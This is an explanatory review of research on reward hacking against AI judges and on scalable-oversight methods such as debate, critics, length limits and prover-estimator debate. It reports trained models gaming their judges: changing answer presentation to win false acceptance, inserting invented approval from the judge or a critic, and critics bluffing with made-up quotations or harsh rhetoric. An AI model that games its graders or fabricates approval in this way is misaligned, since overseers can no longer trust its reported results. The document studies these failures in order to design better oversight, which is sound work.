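An AI judge can fail even when it is given the correct answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in one of 16 training runs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and rewarded those it judged correct. Su also tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it hadn't trained on. After about 400 training steps, the share of SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o marked correct jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

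The model hadn't learned the answers. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions correct, but only 6.7% of all its answers contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% before training. Among the answers marked correct, 85% lacked the reference answer. The post's summary applies the 6.7% to the answers marked correct, but its table shows that the figure covers all the answers. The post doesn't explain why GPT-4o marked only 31.3% correct on this sample when the training curve had reached about 95%.

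Searching the text for the reference answer is a crude check, but its crudeness can't explain a gap this wide. The judge was also consistent. Over five repeated gradings, its average was 33.1%, and 95% to 97% of answers got the same grade every time, so regrading with the same judge would not have exposed the problem.

The model had changed how it presented its answers. To test the effect of presentation alone, Su had a language model restructure the answers of normally behaved models without changing what they said. The share that GPT-4o marked correct rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. The rewriting model may have caused some of this rise by improving the answers themselves, especially as a stronger rewriter produced larger gains. On SimpleQA, restructuring the exploiting model's answers raised its score by 10 points with the first rewriter and lowered it by about one with the stronger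 one. On HotpotQA, its score fell by 4 to 5 points with either rewriter, which suggests that its presentation already suited the judge there.

A length penalty would have lowered the reward for the exploiting model's answers, which were longer, but probably not by enough to discourage them. On HotpotQA, the judge marked 24.0% of the original model's answers correct and 50.7% of the exploiting model's. Suppose that half the attempts at a question use the misleading presentation and are three times as long as the rest. Under the multiplicative discount that Li and colleagues used, with α at 0.33, the misleading answers would earn an average reward of 0.34, compared with 0.21 for plain answers, so training would still favour the misleading ones. Plain answers would earn more only if α were above about 2.5, which is more than seven times as high. Li and colleagues found that a much stronger discount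 removed most of the improvement in quality.

A model can exploit an AI judge with short answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the AI judge still rewarded them. A length penalty would have strengthened the incentive to give such answers.

Su switched to a much shorter set of instructions for the judge and hasn't seen the problem since. That is weak evidence that the new instructions fixed it, because the problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs. The new judge still needs a reference answer, which nobody has for the lease.

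### Accuracy on fixed answers and robustness in training

A test on fixed answers measures how often a judge is right about answers that weren't written to exploit it. Robustness in training is how well the judge still tells good answers from bad ones while a policy learns to exploit its mistakes. Suppose one judge accepts 5% of wrong answers, always because of the same phrase, and another accepts 10%, with no pattern that a policy could learn. The first does better on the fixed test. But in training, the policy can learn to use that phrase every time, which pushes the first judge's false acceptance rate toward 100%, while the second's stays at 10%.

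The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise says that wrongly rejecting good answers tends to slow learning, whereas a pattern of false acceptances that a policy can exploit may stall training or make it collapse. Combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

A judge's accuracy on fixed answers can still be a useful guide to how well it works in training. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to operate phone apps under four sources of reward. The most accurate source, at 94.6%, produced a best success rate of 54.6% on the easier tasks, and a source with 92.2% accuracy produced 45.4%. The other two were both 88.8% accurate, but the one that was more often right when it judged an attempt successful produced 42.6%, against 39.9% for the other. Four sources are too few to establish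 a rule. Success on a phone task also leaves evidence outside the model's own text, which the argument about lodgers mostly doesn't.

A more capable judge doesn't always give a better reward. When *QUBRIC* (2026) used a Claude Sonnet model as the judge, the judge rewarded longer answers, and more of the trained policy's outputs hit the token limit. An open judge with 32 billion parameters gave competitive results.

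A judge can also stay reliable throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes a judge that rewards each answer with the estimated probability that it is right. The researchers adjusted the judge so that, for instance, answers given a 70% chance would be right about 70% of the time. As the policy changed, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The policy's answers grew longer, but the extra length didn't increase the reward. The experiment used a small policy and questions with an answer key. The judge didn't see the key, but the researchers needed it to confirm that the rewards weren't inflated.

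Without an answer key, a developer can score the results with judges that weren't used in training. In *How2Everything* (2026), a model trained to write practical instructions gained 13.2 points according to the judge used in training and about 9.2 according to each of two outside judges. So most of the improvement may be real, unless the outside judges share the training judge's weaknesses, as GPT-4.1 shared those of the gold-standard judge.

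## Debate, critique and limits on the length of arguments

An AI judge might assess answers more accurately if another model looked for mistakes first. In debate, one model answers a question, a critic attacks the answer, and the judge decides after reading both. The answering model gets a higher reward when the judge accepts its answer, and the critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects it. Supporters hope that a critic will usually find it easier to point out a real mistake than to invent a convincing one, so that the judge only has to settle the disputed point.

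In the lease example, a critic might write that clause 14 goes on to require the landlord's written consent, which the answer leaves out. A judge who doesn't have time to read all forty pages of the lease can still check that one sentence. The critic can also point out omissions that a judge who reads only the answer would be unlikely to notice, such as the missing caveat about Schedule C.

A critic that attacks every verdict that lacks a quotation would also make answers more likely to keep their quotations under a length penalty. But the critique is another argument that the judge has to assess, and its length can sway the judge too.

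### Debates about stories

Most early experiments used the QuALITY stories. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, describes the usual design. Two debaters argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge can't see, and can support their case with certified quotations. The alternative is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

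Experiments on debate have had varied results, as Kenton and colleagues recount. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported gains with AI debaters when the judge couldn't see the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, had more mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

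Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of debate's gains came from debaters quoting passages that the judge couldn't otherwise read. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge has the story. In the experiments where debate worked best, much of the benefit probably came from these quotations, and a length penalty that removed them would have removed that benefit too. They also note that consultancy was a weak baseline, because the adviser often had to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen.

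These studies mostly used models that had not been trained to debate. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant improvement from such training. But it assigned debaters the wrong side half the time, so it couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers, which is what developers want from debate training.

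### Training a solver against a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this directly by adding a critic to the maths training described earlier, in which a weaker AI judge provided the reward. One policy, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as both solver and critic on AIME-style problems, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward, r, was the share of verdicts that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. For comparison, the researchers trained one policy on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another on the answer key.

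| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge alone and the answer key, or about 45% of the gap.

More importantly, accuracy with a critic levelled off about 40% of the way through training and held, whereas with the judge alone it peaked and then fell. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so can't stop training there. On questions like the one about the lease, a method that holds its accuracy could be worth far more than two points.

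The comparison isn't quite even. For debate, the researchers quartered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. Reward hacking may have appeared later partly because the solver was learning more slowly. The evidence is also limited to three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the answer key.

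The transcripts suggest that the critic changed what the policy learned. Without a critic, the solver began inserting remarks in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and at lunch a colleague learns only that letter 8 has already been typed. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 had not yet arrived, answered 128, and added invented approval from the critic and the judge. The real judge retraced the argument and accepted it. A critic could have exposed the mistake in one sentence by pointing out that the secretary might also have typed letter 9 before lunch.

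When training included a critic, the solver no longer wrote such remarks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one published example, a solution relied on a value that no valid set of numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the answer. In another, the solution was right and the critic made up an objection, which the judge worked through and dismissed.

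The critic's prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but the reward was only for rejections, and by late in training the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In a post about the work, the researchers compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They can tolerate some dishonesty because they discard the critic after training, so a tenant using the finished model would see only the solver's answer.

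### A word limit on the critic

This experiment depended on a length limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's length bias. Accuracy then collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues report in the post.

They don't explain the collapse step by step, but the reward rule may explain why it happens. Suppose the judge accepts 75% of right solutions and 25% of wrong ones. A right solution then earns 0.5 more on average, which gives the model a clear signal to learn from. If longer critiques cut those rates to 4% and 2%, the difference is only 0.02, and the randomness in eight verdicts would mostly hide it.

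The researchers therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. This stopped the critic from taking over and kept training stable, even though the judge had a length bias, the critic was learning to exploit it, and the reward did not use an answer key. The experiment is the closest available test of a length cap on natural-language argument.

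This success is harder to apply to the lease answer. The limit didn't apply to solutions, so the solver could justify itself at any length. The critic could also reason privately at any length before writing its 100 words. Words within the limit carried no penalty, so a critic that had written 90 words had no incentive to drop a useful sentence, whereas a penalty on every token would have created one.

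The three limits provide little evidence about how short is too short. Kenton and colleagues pooled them with a fourth run that used a different prompt, because training and peak accuracy looked similar in all four, and they don't give separate results. If 50 words did as well as 150, either the longer explanations contained little more that was useful or the judge didn't use it. With 150 words, the critic used at least some of the extra room to apply pressure. It became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy didn't fall.

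Kenton and colleagues still regard the limit as a real drawback, since it may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error that the judge will otherwise miss. The problem may look smaller in competition maths than it is elsewhere, because a critic can often identify a false step in one sentence. Suppose the best objection to the lease answer is that three clauses, read together, make the student a subtenant. The critic would have to quote all three and explain how they interact, and the quotations alone might exceed 50 words.

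In one of their unsuccessful experiments, which had no critic, the researchers told the solver to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit, hoping the judge would find short steps easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and later fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting took effort away from the maths. The experiment capped each step instead of the whole solution, so it is only loosely comparable to a length penalty, but it gives reason not to assume that smaller pieces make a judge more reliable.

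More argument helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers switched off the judge's chain of thought and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems alone. The critic then used bluffs, including made-up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. When the solver could write a rebuttal, the judge focused more on the mathematical details, and the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra turn. A developer who sets one length limit for every judge may therefore cut text that only weaker judges need.

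### Critics that win with bad arguments

Another team trained debaters in 2026 and had more trouble with the critic. Their solver and critic were a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the weaker of their two judges was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With that judge, the solver became more accurate than it did without a critic, though less accurate than with an answer key. But the judge rejected more and more right answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer form of the debate, it first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

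Each turn could run to 768 tokens, several times the length that Kenton and colleagues allowed. A tighter limit might have helped, but the critic doesn't seem to have relied mainly on length, and calling a solution incorrect in capital letters takes only a few words. The critics at Google DeepMind also used capitals and bold type within their limits.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's policy could already solve most of its problems before training. A critic that is rewarded for every rejection but has few real mistakes to find may have to invent some. The solver could still improve because training compares attempts at the same problem, so a judge that rejects most right answers still gives a useful signal if it rejects wrong ones even more often.

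A third team asked whether the critic needs training. They imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On hard programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered solution accuracy. Adding an unselected critique reversed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear further difference.

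That seems to conflict with the experiments at Google DeepMind, where critics that didn't train alongside the solver brought no improvement. But the two methods differ, because selection can only pick from what a model already writes, whereas training can gradually teach a policy to defeat a fixed critic in ways it wouldn't have tried at the start. The selection experiment also used only 28 problems, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

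One of its published examples shows how a critique can produce the right verdict for the wrong reason. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. For a centre joined to two other points, the formula gives 6. The critique claimed that the correct figure was 4, and the judge fully accepted the critique. The correct figure is 5, because from the centre it takes one move to reach a first point, one to return, and three more on average to reach the other. A judge that accepted 4 here might also have accepted it against a correct formula.

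### When a judge can use a critique

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critique helps, without training any models. A stronger model proposed a solution, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. In the comparison, the stronger model defended its solution unopposed. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual grid puzzles.

They scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score is high only if the judge finds most of the answers of that kind and mislabels few others as that kind. If 80% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

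The researchers also reviewed some correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution for itself. The table gives the change in macro-F1, in points out of 100, and how often the judge did its own checking.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
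| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, lowering their false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points with little change in how often the judge rejected right answers. The gain for the larger Qwen pair halved to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt, so the size of the gains is less certain than the overall pattern. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent adviser didn't help that pair as much as debate did, which suggests that opposition mattered more than extra text.

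Elasky and colleagues conclude that, for a critic to help, it must be better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge must check its claims. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing. Once the gpt-oss judge had a critique to read, it mostly stopped checking and summarised the dispute instead.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers have since changed their explanation. The paper said that a judge's raw ability didn't predict the result. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds maths problems and says that debate helps when the judge is above some threshold of capability. A threshold fits the results on the programming tasks, where the judge that benefited could solve 65% of the problems by itself, compared with 59% and 52% for the other two. But the judges that benefited on the puzzles could solve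 only 13% and 29%, so no single solve rate can be the threshold for both tasks.

Rebuttals added nothing here. For the three pairs that gained, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique from a capable critic may be enough to label one answer, so the exchange can be short. Elasky and colleagues don't extend this finding to training, where the weaker judge at Google DeepMind did benefit from a rebuttal.

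All these experiments scored verdicts against known answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that value judgements and questions without a clear right answer may be harder to judge, because the judge has no objective result to help separate sound reasoning from persuasion. But in one respect, grading only the final answer made their judge's task harder. When a critic found a real error in a solution, the final answer could still be correct, so the judge had to work out the answer again. A judge assessing the lease answer's reasoning could mark it down for the faulty inference.

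### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate assumes that a critic who knows an argument is wrong can show where. But Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

An example from arithmetic shows how a critic can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Suppose a model claims that 8,051 is prime, meaning that no smaller number except 1 divides it. Only divisors up to 89 need checking, so the model splits them into three ranges, 2 to 30, 31 to 60 and 61 to 89, and states for each one that it contains no divisor. A critic can find that 83 divides 8,051 and reject the last statement. Now suppose the model makes the same argument, with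 a thousand ranges, about a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that the number isn't prime without finding a divisor, so the critic can tell that at least one of the statements is false. But the critic would have to find a divisor to say which one, and no known method on ordinary computers could do that in a reasonable time. The model that made the argument can't identify the false statement either.

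In this case the critic could point to the fast test, which mathematicians trust. Most arguments have no such test, so the critic can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge learns almost nothing from this objection.

A word limit doesn't remove the problem, because the error is hard to find due to the amount of searching required, and shortening the text doesn't reduce that. Each statement about a range is only a few words long, and a debate that examines one range at a time stays short at every turn. A limit on the whole argument would only push the model to write "no smaller number divides it", which is just as false and gives the critic even less to examine.

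### Probabilities in place of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier solution that makes arguments longer by requiring the model to write out everything a person would need to check the claim. For a large software change, the model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. A length penalty would work against this requirement.

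Prover-estimator debate follows only one part of an argument at a time. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and says that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. If neither model can find the error, the estimator wins, because the prover has to show that a particular probability is wrong.

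In the 600-digit example with ten ranges, the estimator knows that at least one range contains a divisor but can't tell which, so it gives each of the ten statements a 90% chance of being true. If they are treated as independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%, which makes the prover's claim doubtful. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the 90% figures is wrong, but it knows no more than the estimator about where the divisor is. If the prover could rule out a range by checking it, the estimator could do the same with similar effort and raise that probability to 100%.

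Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for yes-or-no questions where the correct answer has a proof that someone with access to human judgement could check. An honest prover can always win if it has a suitable way to break the problem into parts it can solve. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation, even if the argument is obfuscated.

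A suitable breakdown has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion much. Suppose an argument has ten independent steps and fails if any of them is wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 90% chance, but if each has a 95% chance, that falls to 60%. The protocol will tend to reject such an argument even when it is correct. By contrast, suppose three independent clauses would each let the tenant take a lodger, and each has an 80% chance of applying. The chance that at least one applies is 99%, and it is still 98% if each clause's chance drops to 75%.

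Stable arguments may therefore need some redundancy, which a length penalty is likely to treat as padding. If the penalty removed two of the three clauses because the judge already accepted the verdict with one, the probability that the verdict was justified would fall from 99% to 80%.

Besides stability, the mathematical guarantees assume reliable human judgement on the small claims at the end. They also assume players that have found nearly the best strategies available, which real training may not produce. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects it. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with the protocol on long texts where they could verify the answers. They present the work as a study of misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the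 theory's assumptions.

### Training answers to be easy to check

A developer can also reward the answer itself for being easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) tried this on grade-school maths. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was right. A larger model earned reward for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be right in one role and wrong in the other. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated. The researchers found a tension between how well a model performed and how easily others could follow and check its solutions, and presented the game as a way to manage that tension.

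This kind of reward could, in principle, distinguish evidence from padding. It would favor a quotation that helped the verifier separate right answers from wrong ones, but not a restatement of the verdict. However, the method requires labels showing which solutions are right, both to train the verifier and to reward the two roles. The researchers hoped that later methods would need few or no such labels. A developer who has them could already use them to make a length penalty safer.

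A critic can have trouble persuading the judge even when it is trained with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues trained one this way while keeping the solver and the judge fixed. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when its reward depended on its own verdict, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's decisions may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge's first assessment may have been too hard to change.
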